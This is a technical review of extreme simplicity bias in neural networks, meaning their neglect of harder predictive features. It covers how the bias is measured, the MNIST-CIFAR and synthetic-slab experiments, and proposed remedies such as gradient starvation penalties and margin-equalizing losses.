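# How Training Choices Change Neural Networks' Neglect of Harder Features

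## What extreme simplicity bias is and how it is measured

Extreme simplicity bias occurs when two properties of the input each give the right answer, one simple and the other harder to extract, and a trained neural network uses only the simple one. Changing the harder property then has no effect on the network's predictions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) documented this pattern on data built for the purpose. In practice, the simple property is often the wrong one to use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites pneumonia-detection networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-ray scans. Engineers can change particular training choices if those cause the neglect, but they need another remedy if it comes with gradient training itself.

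A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, its weights, to compute a score f(x) from an input x. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of the score gives the predicted class. A loss function, commonly log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), penalizes each prediction. With this function, a score of magnitude 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if its sign is correct and about 3.05 if its sign is wrong. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. On one data set, Shah and colleagues used 50,000 examples in batches of 256, or about 195 steps per epoch. They trained for at most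 500 epochs and stopped early if the training loss fell below 0.01.

Their everyday example is telling white swans from bears. The simple feature is color, which classifies nearly every picture correctly and requires little more than a brightness threshold. The harder feature is shape, which would do slightly better because polar bears are white too, but requires a far more complex computation.

### Counting linear pieces

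Simplicity has to be measured independently of which features networks prefer, or the claim that they prefer simple features becomes true by definition. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy available from that feature alone.

Each coordinate in their synthetic data needs a known number of linear pieces to separate the classes. On a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. On a slab coordinate, the two classes occupy alternating bands, and the boundary needs four pieces for five bands or six for seven. The main data set has one linear coordinate and 49 five-band coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. A second set has one five-band coordinate and 49 seven-band ones, so even its simplest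 feature needs a nonlinear boundary. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates so that no single input number carries a feature by itself. On a noisy version of the linear coordinate, a tenth of the examples fall at random in the gap around zero, which limits the accuracy achievable from that coordinate to 95%.

The MNIST-CIFAR dataset applies the same idea to images. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The count of linear pieces applies to these images only by analogy. Shah and colleagues treat the digit as the counterpart of the linear coordinate and the photograph as the counterpart of the slabs. Hardly anyone would dispute that the digits are simpler than the photographs, but this ranking rests more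 on intuition than on the definition.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a simple feature as one with a short description, and estimates the description's length from how few examples a network needs to learn the feature. This method works for any data, but it makes the measure of simplicity less independent of the behavior it is meant to explain.

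### The randomization test

Reliance means how far the network's predictions change when someone randomizes, flips or removes a feature. Shah and colleagues randomize. On the MNIST-CIFAR images the test goes like this:

1. Train the network as usual and leave it fixed from then on.
2. Take the test images and give each one the digit half of another image drawn at random. The photograph and the label stay where they were, so the digit now carries no information about the label.
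3. Run the network on these images and compute its accuracy and its AUC.
4. Start again from the original test images and shuffle the photographs instead.

The AUC (here the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well the scores rank the examples. It is 1.0 when every positive example scores above every negative one, and about 0.5 when the order is random and the classes are balanced.

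| Feature shuffled | Randomized AUC of 0.5 | Randomized AUC of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (digit) | The network depended on the digit | The network did not need the digit |
| Harder (photograph) | The network depended on the photograph | The network did not need the photograph |

Extreme simplicity bias is the combination of an AUC of 0.5 in the first row, where the simple feature is shuffled, and 1.0 in the second, where the harder feature is shuffled. Neither number is enough alone, as an invented network shows. One hidden unit carries the simple feature s and another carries the harder feature h. Each equals +1 or −1 and matches the label, and the network's score is 3s + h. Shuffling h leaves every positive example with a score of 2 or 4 and every negative one with −2 or −4, so the AUC is 1.0 even though h affects the score. Shuffling s instead lowers accuracy to 50%, the same as if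 the network ignored h, but the AUC is 0.75 because h still lifts some positives above some negatives. The AUC would fall to 0.5 only if the score depended on s alone. Because the AUC can stay at 1.0 even when h affects the score, Shah and colleagues also compare the scores themselves, which should be essentially identical before and after the harder feature is shuffled.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extend the test to data that isn't already divided into halves. They look for a small set of directions in the input space such that the network's output stays about the same when the rest of the input comes from a different example. They also require that a separate network trained only on the rest of the input reach high accuracy, which rules out the possibility that the first network merely ignored noise.

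Removing a feature doesn't necessarily stop a network from using that part of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the digit half of such images and noted that a network may still use that half, because a one has few white pixels and so looks more like a blank patch than a zero does.

### Decodability, and why it needs a baseline

A network can represent a feature without using it. Suppose the invented network's score is s, with a weight of zero on the unit that carries h. Its predictions don't depend on h, but a probe, which is a new linear classifier trained on the frozen network's activations, would still recover h with 100% accuracy because it can put its own weight on that unit. Decodability is the accuracy that such a probe reaches. In the probe's training data, s must not predict h, because otherwise the probe could score well by using s instead of h.

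This also happens outside invented networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with roughly 80% accuracy, about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When networks started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy was 60 to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

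Even a network with random weights can preserve much of the information in its input, so a probe score means little without a score from the same probe on the untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed untrained versions of two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. In one data set, each picture showed a large letter built out of small copies of another letter. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In another data set, each picture showed a shape with a texture and a color. Color was the easiest to decode from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture, and it was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

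The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from a probe score. Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks on pictures in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. The networks favored color over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. The less favored feature was sometimes less decodable than in the untrained network, as shape was at two layers of AlexNet when color also predicted the label. Comparing that score only with guessing would suggest that the network had learned some shape, when training had removed some of the shape information already there.

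Some papers also use "extreme simplicity bias" to describe a network's internal representation. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a network with this bias as one that effectively "forgets" everything but the simple features, which a probe can test. The definition used here concerns only predictions, so a network can meet it even if the harder feature is intact in its representation.

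### Exceptions in the training data

So far the simple feature has been fully predictive, meaning right on every training example. Many data sets also contain conflicting examples, where that feature points to the wrong label. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) describes a frog class that consists mostly of frogs in swamps, with a frog at a beach as the exception.

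The usual measure for such data is worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) sort examples into groups by label and simple feature, compute accuracy in each group, and report the lowest. They made their Waterbirds images by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a bird on the wrong background, including only 56 waterbirds on land. An ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

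Worst-group accuracy is a coarser measure than the randomization test. The invented network with score 3s + h and the one with score s both get every conflicting example wrong, so both have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though only the second ignores the harder feature.

A result from fully predictive data need not carry over to data with exceptions, because the pressure on the network differs. When the simple feature is always right, a network that uses nothing else makes no training errors, and it can lower its loss further just by enlarging its scores. Put in 5% of conflicting examples, and the same network gets all of those wrong at a high cost each. Marty and colleagues express the trade-off as a sum that an idealized learner minimizes:

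total cost = length of the rule + N × extra cost per example,

where N is the number of training examples and the extra cost counts the bits lost to imperfect predictions. If the simple rule is perfect, its extra cost is zero and it stays the cheaper one at any N. If it has exceptions, its bill grows with every example until the longer rule pays for itself.

The pressure does not guarantee that the network learns the harder feature, since it can memorize the exceptions. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified 40% of new images in its worst group. A small number of exceptions can also be too weak a signal. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on 256 strings of 32 bits. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could read, and the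 other half contained a harder one, which required checking whether two bits differ. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, yet the network preferred the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably decode the harder feature only in networks that relied on it. With so few examples, though, the sum above would favor the short rule anyway.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on their own versions of Waterbirds, varying how often the background matched the bird. The networks had been pretrained on a large photograph collection. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when background and bird were unrelated, 73.8% when they matched in 95% of training images, and 38.4% when they always matched. All three networks reached about 94% on birds against plain grey. The last network therefore relied heavily on backgrounds but did not show extreme simplicity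 bias, because it could still classify by the bird when the background was removed.

When the background fully predicts the label, with every waterbird in the training set on water and every landbird on land, the labels do not determine whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds. A worst-group accuracy of 0% then shows that the model uses a different feature from the one the experimenter intended, and fitting the training data better would not change that. Methods that give conflicting examples more influence cannot help either, because the training set contains none.

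### Learned first or never used

Many networks learn simple features before harder ones, but they may still make full use of the harder features by the end of training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network with two outputs, one for the value of a single input bit and the other for whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned the first task almost at once and the second much later, and finished with perfect accuracy on both. It had to learn the harder feature because a separate output, with its own errors, depended on it. When both features predict the same label, the network doesn't have to learn the harder one.

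A network trained with a single label can still switch from an easy feature to a harder one. In one of Hermann and Lampinen's runs, the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time and the harder one 90%. Before training, a probe could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but could not decode the harder one. Reliance on the easy feature rose sharply in the early epochs, then declined as the network learned the harder one. In extreme simplicity bias, this later shift never happens. A randomization test run during the early epochs cannot distinguish the two cases, so a reliance score should be reported with the length of training or the training loss.

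## The 2020 experiments and later tests on the same images

Shah and colleagues tested whether extreme simplicity bias depends on a particular network or training method. They changed the architecture, the optimizer and several other settings, and ran the randomization test on the trained networks. Whenever the simple feature was fully predictive and training started from random weights, shuffling the simple feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5, while shuffling all the harder features at once left it at 1.0.

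| What changed | Data | Versions tried | AUC with the simple feature shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Synthetic | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, with one or two layers | 0.49–0.51 |
| Architecture | MNIST-CIFAR images, with three choices of classes | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Optimizer and activation function | Synthetic | SGD, Adam and RMSProp, each with four activation functions | 0.50 |
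| Dropout and weight penalty | Synthetic | Dropout up to 10%, penalty up to 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Size of the random starting weights | Synthetic | 0.1 to 10 times the usual | 0.49–0.51 |
| Number of harder features | Synthetic | 1 to 249 | 0.50–0.51 |

Adam and RMSProp are optimizers that divide each weight's update by a running measure of the recent size of its gradients. An activation function is the nonlinear operation each unit applies to its input. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at every training step, and the weight penalty, or weight decay, adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. Engineers use both to reduce overfitting. The dropout rates here were low, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavy dropout.

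Shuffling the harder features also left the scores themselves essentially unchanged. An attack on the trained networks also showed that they neglected these features. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would ruin the predictions when added to every input. For a DenseNet-121 trained on the images, 99.3% of that change fell on the digit.

The networks neglected the harder features even though they had enough data and capacity to learn them. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate and kept the same number of examples, the networks learned the harder coordinates and reached 100% accuracy. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the car and truck photographs alone. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

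The table compares optimizers only on synthetic data, using a fully connected network with two layers of 100 units. All four image networks were trained using SGD with the same settings. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell to a fifth of its value every 30 epochs, and momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next, was 0.9. The image result therefore holds across architectures, but these experiments don't show whether it holds across optimizers or learning rates.

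Changing the starting weights did weaken the bias. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on seven-band coordinates only, so that it had to use them. They then replaced one coordinate that the network was not using with a linear one, and continued training. The network learned to use the linear coordinate alongside those it already used. They also started training from weighted averages of the pretrained network's weights and a random network's weights. When the random weights made up half the average or more, the network ended up relying only on the linear coordinate. With the data and architecture unchanged, the starting weights alone could determine whether the bias was extreme.

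### A simple feature that is only 95% accurate

One might excuse the networks so far, because the simple feature gave them everything they needed. Shah and colleagues removed that excuse by making the simple feature worse than the harder ones. Their data set had 40,000 training examples with one noisy linear coordinate, good for at most 95% accuracy, and 49 seven-band coordinates, each good for 100%. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes, with one or two layers of 100, 200 or 300 units, and searched over every combination of these settings:

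- learning rate: 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3
- batch size: 4, 16, 64 or 256
- momentum: 0, 0.9 or 0.95
- weight decay: 0, 0.00005 or 0.0005

Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network size and kept the one with the best accuracy on separate validation data. Each run lasted up to 10 million steps, or 1,000 epochs at the smallest batch size and 64,000 at the largest. Training stopped early if the loss diverged or fell below 0.01.

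The six winners reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data, and shuffling the noisy linear coordinate lowered this to about 50%. These results are stronger evidence than a single training run would be, because a network that had learned even one of the seven-band coordinates well would have scored near 100% on the validation data and won. The winning settings had no obvious pattern, with batch sizes from 16 to 256 and learning rates from 0.01 upward (one is given as 1.0, which is not among the values listed for the search).

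The noise in this experiment is mild, though. The noisy tenth of the examples are ambiguous because their linear coordinate lies near zero and does not clearly indicate either class. A conflicting example, whose coordinate clearly indicates the wrong class, would have a much larger loss. Suppose a network's score is ten times the linear coordinate. An ambiguous example at 0.05 gets a score of 0.5, and its loss is 0.47 if its label is positive and 0.97 if it is negative. A conflicting example at 0.7 with a negative label gets a score of 7 and a loss of about 7. The data set has no conflicting examples, so the result does not show whether a network would still ignore the harder features if the simple one sometimes clearly indicated the wrong class.

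The networks also lowered their loss by memorizing ambiguous training examples. A single cut on the linear coordinate misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, but the six winners misclassified only about 40 to 640, so they had fitted most of the ambiguous examples individually. They almost certainly used the other 49 coordinates to do this, because ambiguous examples with nearly the same linear coordinate can have opposite labels. But they used those coordinates only to pick out individual training examples. If they had learned the bands, test accuracy would have risen. Stronger weight decay prevented this memorization but had no other benefit. Training and test accuracy both stayed at 95%, even after 10 million steps.

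### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which can correct individual mistakes if the networks make different ones. Shah and colleagues first tested ensembles on data where every coordinate had five bands, so all were equally simple. They kept the training set small so that a single network reached only about 75% accuracy on test data. Networks with different random starts relied on different coordinates, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%. They then used data that combined noise-free seven-band coordinates with a linear coordinate that had 50% noise and could give 75% accuracy by itself. Every network relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%.

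Adversarial training should have a better chance of making a network use the harder features, provided the attacker is strong enough. It trains the network on inputs that an attacker has altered, within a fixed distance, to raise the loss as much as possible. A network that uses all the features is harder to fool than one that relies on a single feature, because the attacker has to change many features instead of making one small change.

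Shah and colleagues built a data set on which they could calculate how strong an attack a classifier could withstand. It had ten five-band coordinates with narrow gaps between the bands and ten seven-band coordinates with wide gaps. A classifier that used only the simpler, five-band coordinates could withstand changes up to a distance of 0.30, and one that used all twenty could withstand changes up to 0.62. Networks with two layers of 1,000 units trained successfully against attacks of up to 0.25, but they used only the five-band coordinates, and shuffling the seven-band ones did not affect their accuracy. At 0.30 and above, training failed and the networks did no better than guessing, even when their width was doubled to 2,000 units.

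Adversarial training produced no network that used the harder features, but this result is less conclusive than it seems. The simple features were enough to withstand the attack wherever training worked, and training failed in the range where a network would have needed the harder ones.

On the MNIST-CIFAR images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from roughly zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks still ignored the photograph, but their table gives accuracies of about 50% with the photographs shuffled, which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs. The table gives the same 50% for ordinarily trained networks, which certainly did not depend on them, so the column is probably mislabelled and shows accuracy with the digits shuffled. If so, it shows that the digit determined the predictions after adversarial training, but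 not that the photograph had no influence on the networks' scores.

### What the 2020 experiments left out

Training stopped after 500 epochs or once the loss fell below 0.01, except in the noisy experiment and the adversarial training on synthetic data. A loss of 0.01 means the network typically gives the correct class a probability of about 99%. The simple feature alone can bring the loss that low, so training could end before showing what the network would have learned later. The noisy experiment allowed far more training steps but used a different kind of data.

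Shah and colleagues did not use data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images, or sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient after a small move that raises the loss. They wrote that the failure of their grid search does not necessarily mean that SGD and its variants cannot mitigate the bias. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, supported acceptance but cited other reviewers' concerns about overly broad claims as a reason not to raise the score.

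Later tests have reproduced the central image result. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports a new run on the same kind of images, again with car and truck classes. Accuracy was about 48% with the digits shuffled and 99.9% with the photographs shuffled. Adding the paper's own regularizer, an extra term in the loss, made almost no difference. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* extends the images to ten classes, each with its own digit and type of photograph, and also finds that the network relied mainly on the digits.

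According to *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025), MNIST-CIFAR has become the standard test of simplicity bias. Similar images are also called Dominoes, often with a different task. In the version that *HSFM* (2026) uses, 3,592 of the training cars are paired with a zero and 398 with a one, so about a tenth of the cars are conflicting examples. The 2020 images have no conflicting examples, so success on this version of Dominoes does not show that a method would overcome the bias on the 2020 images.

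### Labels that require the photograph

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, kept the digits and photographs but changed what the network had to predict. The photograph determined the label, which was automobile, truck, cat or dog. In the training data, automobiles and cats always came with the digit 1, and dogs and trucks with the digit 2. The digit narrowed the answer to two classes, and the network needed the photograph to choose between them. Du added the digit as a fourth channel to the photograph's three color channels and trained a ResNet-18 for 150 epochs using SGD with momentum.

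A network could have solved this task from the photographs alone. To test whether it had, Du measured its reliance on the digits by pairing every class of photograph with both digits and recording the predictions. The network classified 99.73% of the images with a 1 as automobile or cat, whatever the photograph showed. It classified 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats. Overall accuracy was 49.24%, about what one would expect if the digit had caused errors on half the images. The network still relied heavily on the photograph to choose between the animal and the vehicle within each pair. It correctly distinguished animals from vehicles in 96.83% of cases, compared with 98.30% for a network trained on photographs alone.

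Du describes this as a decision tree in which the network uses the simplest feature first, and a harder one only where the simple one does not determine the answer. Du explicitly says that the findings do not contradict the 2020 result. The network's use of the harder feature would be a counterexample only if the digit had been fully predictive, and it was not. The 2020 pattern also reappears within the new task. Among the vehicles, the digit perfectly separates automobiles from trucks, as it did in the original images, and the network relies only on the digit for that distinction. It uses the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals, which the digit cannot do.

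Du also reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label. The classes were the digits 1, 2, 7 and 9, with automobiles beside 1 and 2 and cats beside 7 and 9. The photograph could have narrowed the answer to two classes, but the network did not use it that way. Its predictions matched the digit in 99.24% of all test pairings. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers behaved much like the ResNet-18 in both versions.

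In a separate experiment to measure decodability, Du retrained only the last layer of the network trained on the four photograph classes, using data in which digit and photograph were no longer linked. Accuracy rose from 49.24% to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained only on the photographs. The retrained network almost always told vehicles from animals. When it did, it chose the right class of vehicle or animal about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for the network trained only on the photographs. Some information about the neglected distinction was therefore still available in the final layer. The experiment had no untrained network as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of that information came from training.

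### Blocking the directions that an earlier network used

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, went back to the original task with two classes and a fully predictive digit. This time the images and labels stayed the same and the training procedure changed. The method starts from the fact that a weight matrix amplifies some directions of its input more than others. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, ranks these directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Yunis takes the top directions to be the features that matter most to the network, and prevents the next network from using them:

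1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. In every weight matrix except the last, find the three most amplified input directions and add them to a list of blocked directions.
3. Start a new network from random weights on the same images. At every step, remove from the gradient and the weights any part that lies along a blocked direction.
4. When training ends, add the new network's top directions to the list and start again, for up to 50 rounds.

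The third step replaces G, the gradient for one weight matrix, with G(I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are the blocked directions, written as unit vectors at right angles to each other. For example, if the matrix has two inputs and the first is blocked, a gradient row of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), and the network can learn only from the second input.

The networks were small, with four fully connected layers of 256 hidden units each, and were trained with Adam for about 2,000 epochs per round. Instead of shuffling the photographs, Yunis measured reliance on them by replacing each car photograph with a truck photograph and vice versa, while keeping the digit and label the same. A network that relies only on the photograph gets every swapped image wrong, so its error is 100%, compared with 50% under shuffling.

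The first round was ordinary training, and it again produced extreme simplicity bias. Swapping the digits gave an error of nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds the networks relied increasingly on the photographs, and swapping them eventually produced errors above 70%. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their error on new images rose, as expected when a small fully connected network has to classify photographs.

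In these later networks, gradient training reached a solution that uses the photograph while the digit was still in the image. It is less clear that the networks overcame a preference for the digit. In the first round, the two most amplified directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Later rounds blocked finer and finer details of the digit, and Yunis says the networks eventually switched to the photograph because the digit signal had been destroyed. The effect resembles that of cutting the digit out of the image, after which the 2020 networks also learned the photographs. The new method has the advantage of not needing the digit's location.

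Between early and late rounds, the amount of information that could be decoded about the photographs changed much less than the networks' reliance on them. Yunis trained probes to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at a time. Accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3%, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points, for networks from late rounds. Yunis takes this to confirm that the later networks extract more information from the photographs, but the 4.2-point gap is barely larger than the uncertainty. The thesis also notes that the probe was nearly as large as the original network, which probably raised both scores. Even so, the probe did better than guessing on the early networks, whose predictions ignored the photograph.

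Two variations failed to shift the network's reliance to the photograph. In one, Yunis treated all the numbers in a weight matrix as one long list and blocked a single direction in that much larger space, but a network can easily avoid such a block without learning anything new. The other blocked no directions and used Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the strengths of the directions in each weight matrix's update.

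The blocking method did not clearly help in a larger experiment. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and tested their combined representations with probes on another dataset, CIFAR-100. Groups trained with blocked directions reached 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Both kinds of group also had similarly little variety among their members. Yunis suspects that the blocked networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form, since a direction at right angles to a blocked one can still carry the same information.

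## Why learning of the harder feature stalls, and what longer training does

Training changes a network's weights only in response to error. Once a network has learned a simple feature that fully predicts the label, it has almost no error left, so there is little signal for learning the harder feature. The size of this remaining signal depends on the loss function. Whether longer training makes up for the weak signal depends mostly on whether the data contain examples where the two features conflict.

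### The fading example weight

Write z = y·f(x) for the margin of an example. It is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss is then log(1 + e^(−z)), and its gradient with respect to any weight w in the network is

−[1/(1 + e^z)] · y · ∂f/∂w.

The factor ∂f/∂w differs between weights and carries the information about features. The bracket is the example weight, which depends only on the margin and multiplies the gradient for every weight in the network, whichever feature that weight helps detect.

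| Margin | Loss | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Scores are close to zero at the start of training, so every example has a weight of about 0.5. When an example's loss has fallen to 0.01, its weight is about 0.01, or fifty times smaller. A truck photograph in the MNIST-CIFAR images is then as informative as it was at the first step, but it pushes the network toward detecting trucks only a fiftieth as strongly. An example with loss L has a weight of 1 − e^(−L), which is never more than L, so the average weight over a data set cannot exceed the average loss. Many of the 2020 runs stopped at a loss threshold of 0.01, when at most a fiftieth of the initial signal remained.

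The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), has a sharper cutoff. It gives each example a weight of 1 below a margin of 1 and zero above it, so further training changes nothing once every training example has passed that margin.

A fading gradient holds back the harder feature only if the network is slower to learn it, so that the simple feature has already raised the margins by the time the network begins to learn the harder one. Fading alone favors neither feature. Suppose the score is a·s + b·h, where s and h both equal the label and a and b start at zero. Both coefficients receive the same gradient at every step, so they stay equal.

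### Where the head start comes from

Shah and colleagues proved a theorem in 2020 that shows how large this head start can be. In their simplified data, one coordinate is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. Another is a three-band slab, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 or +1. The remaining coordinates are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units, and training adjusts only the weights into that layer, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√k. Training uses the hinge loss and batches that are a fixed fraction of the training set. It lasts a constant number of large steps, however many coordinates the data have.

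With high probability, the trained network has almost no test error. Each hidden unit has a weight of about 2/√k on the linear coordinate. Its weight on the slab stays close to its random initial value and is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of coordinates. This holds even if the slab separates the classes by a much wider gap.

Learning of the slab stalls because of the first gradient. On the linear coordinate, y times the input is always +1, so every example pushes a hidden unit's weight in the same direction. On the slab coordinate, the class at 0 contributes nothing, and the other class, at −1 and +1, pushes the weight up as often as down. These pushes cancel unless the unit already responds differently to −1 and +1, which it hardly does at the start.

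The theorem does not cover deeper networks, trained output weights or long training with the logistic loss. With the hinge loss, a network that neglects the slab after a few steps can keep neglecting it because the gradient vanishes. The logistic loss always has some gradient, so the theorem establishes the easier feature's head start but not what happens afterwards.

### Gradient starvation

Researchers call the effect of fading example weights "gradient starvation." The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyzes a class in which every example contains one feature but only some contain a second. The network learns the second feature more slowly because the first already removes most of the error. The neglected feature is rare in that analysis, whereas in extreme simplicity bias it is present in every example but harder to extract.

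Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the term a precise definition. They approximated a very wide network by a linear function of its weights and split this function into independent directions, which they called features, each with its own strength. One feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled through shared examples and the network minimizes the logistic loss with weight decay. Their theorem shows that the response to the weaker feature falls, but not that it falls to zero. Morwani and colleagues object that the theorem's conditions are hard to interpret.

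Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were moved slightly apart, just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network did not use the vertical coordinate. Training longer did not restore the curved boundary, nor did weight decay, dropout, Adam or a different architecture.

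The proposed remedy replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, (λ/2)·f(x)², where λ sets the penalty's strength. This stops confident scores from growing without limit. On the crescents, a straight boundary gives high scores to points far from it and low scores to points near it. Bringing the scores closer to one level requires a curved boundary, which the network learned when trained with the penalty.

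The penalty also helped on two image tasks with conflicting examples:

- In Colored MNIST, the network had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. A quarter of the labels were wrong, and color agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of training images. On test images where color agreed only 10% of the time, accuracy after 1,000 epochs was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.
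- In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. A version of the penalty tuned separately for each class raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%.

The penalized network on Colored MNIST had still learned color. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the color, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network's. But it had also learned the digit shapes and was less confident about color. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty using the test images, so they probably overestimated the improvement.

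### Why a sufficient feature can still lose

In many tasks the harder feature alone could bring the loss to zero, while the simple feature has exceptions. One would expect a network to settle on the feature that is always right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain why it may not, using a linear model with three kinds of input:

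- a shortcut, which is +10 or −10 and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples
- a reliable feature, which is +1 or −1 and always equals the label
- a large number of coordinates that contain only random noise

The reliable feature is at a disadvantage only because its values are ten times smaller. It doesn't need more linear pieces than the other feature, since one cut is enough for either.

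When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps enlarging the weights. Their direction approaches that of the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Relying on the shortcut can give a smaller sum than relying on the harder feature, even after including the weights needed to fit the examples the shortcut gets wrong.

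Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples and 3,000 noise coordinates, and the shortcut points to the wrong label in 10 of the examples. A model that uses the reliable feature needs a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1, so its squared weight is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut, whose square is only 0.01, gives 990 examples a margin of 1 but leaves the 10 exceptions at −1. The model can raise these to +1 by memorizing their particular noise, which adds about 4 × 10/3,000 = 0.013 to the sum of squared weights. This disturbs the margins of the other examples, and correcting for that might bring the sum to 0.04, which is still far below 1.

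Puli and colleagues proved that under such conditions a model relies more on the shortcut than on the harder feature, and that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. In their experiment, they trained a model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of which were exceptions to the shortcut. After 50,000 epochs it fitted the training data perfectly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. More training could not be expected to help, because the solution the model was approaching also relies on the shortcut.

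If the shortcut had no exceptions, the preference for larger margins would still let the reliable feature contribute to the score, but only 1/101 of it. In a linear model, then, this preference leads to nearly complete neglect of the reliable feature.

As a remedy, they proposed a loss that falls until the margin reaches a target and then rises again. This pushes all examples toward the same margin, which the shortcut cannot produce because it pushes its exceptions toward the wrong label. They proved that in the linear task, with fewer inputs than examples, only the reliable feature gives every example an equal margin. Versions of this loss also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

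Neither this loss nor the output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues obviously prevents a network from relying only on a simple feature that is fully predictive. With λ = 0.01, an example's penalized loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.36. A network can reach that minimum on every MNIST-CIFAR training image without using the photograph, by outputting +3.36 for every image with a one and −3.36 for every image with a zero. The penalty might still change which solution training finds, but the penalized loss is no lower for a network that also uses the photograph.

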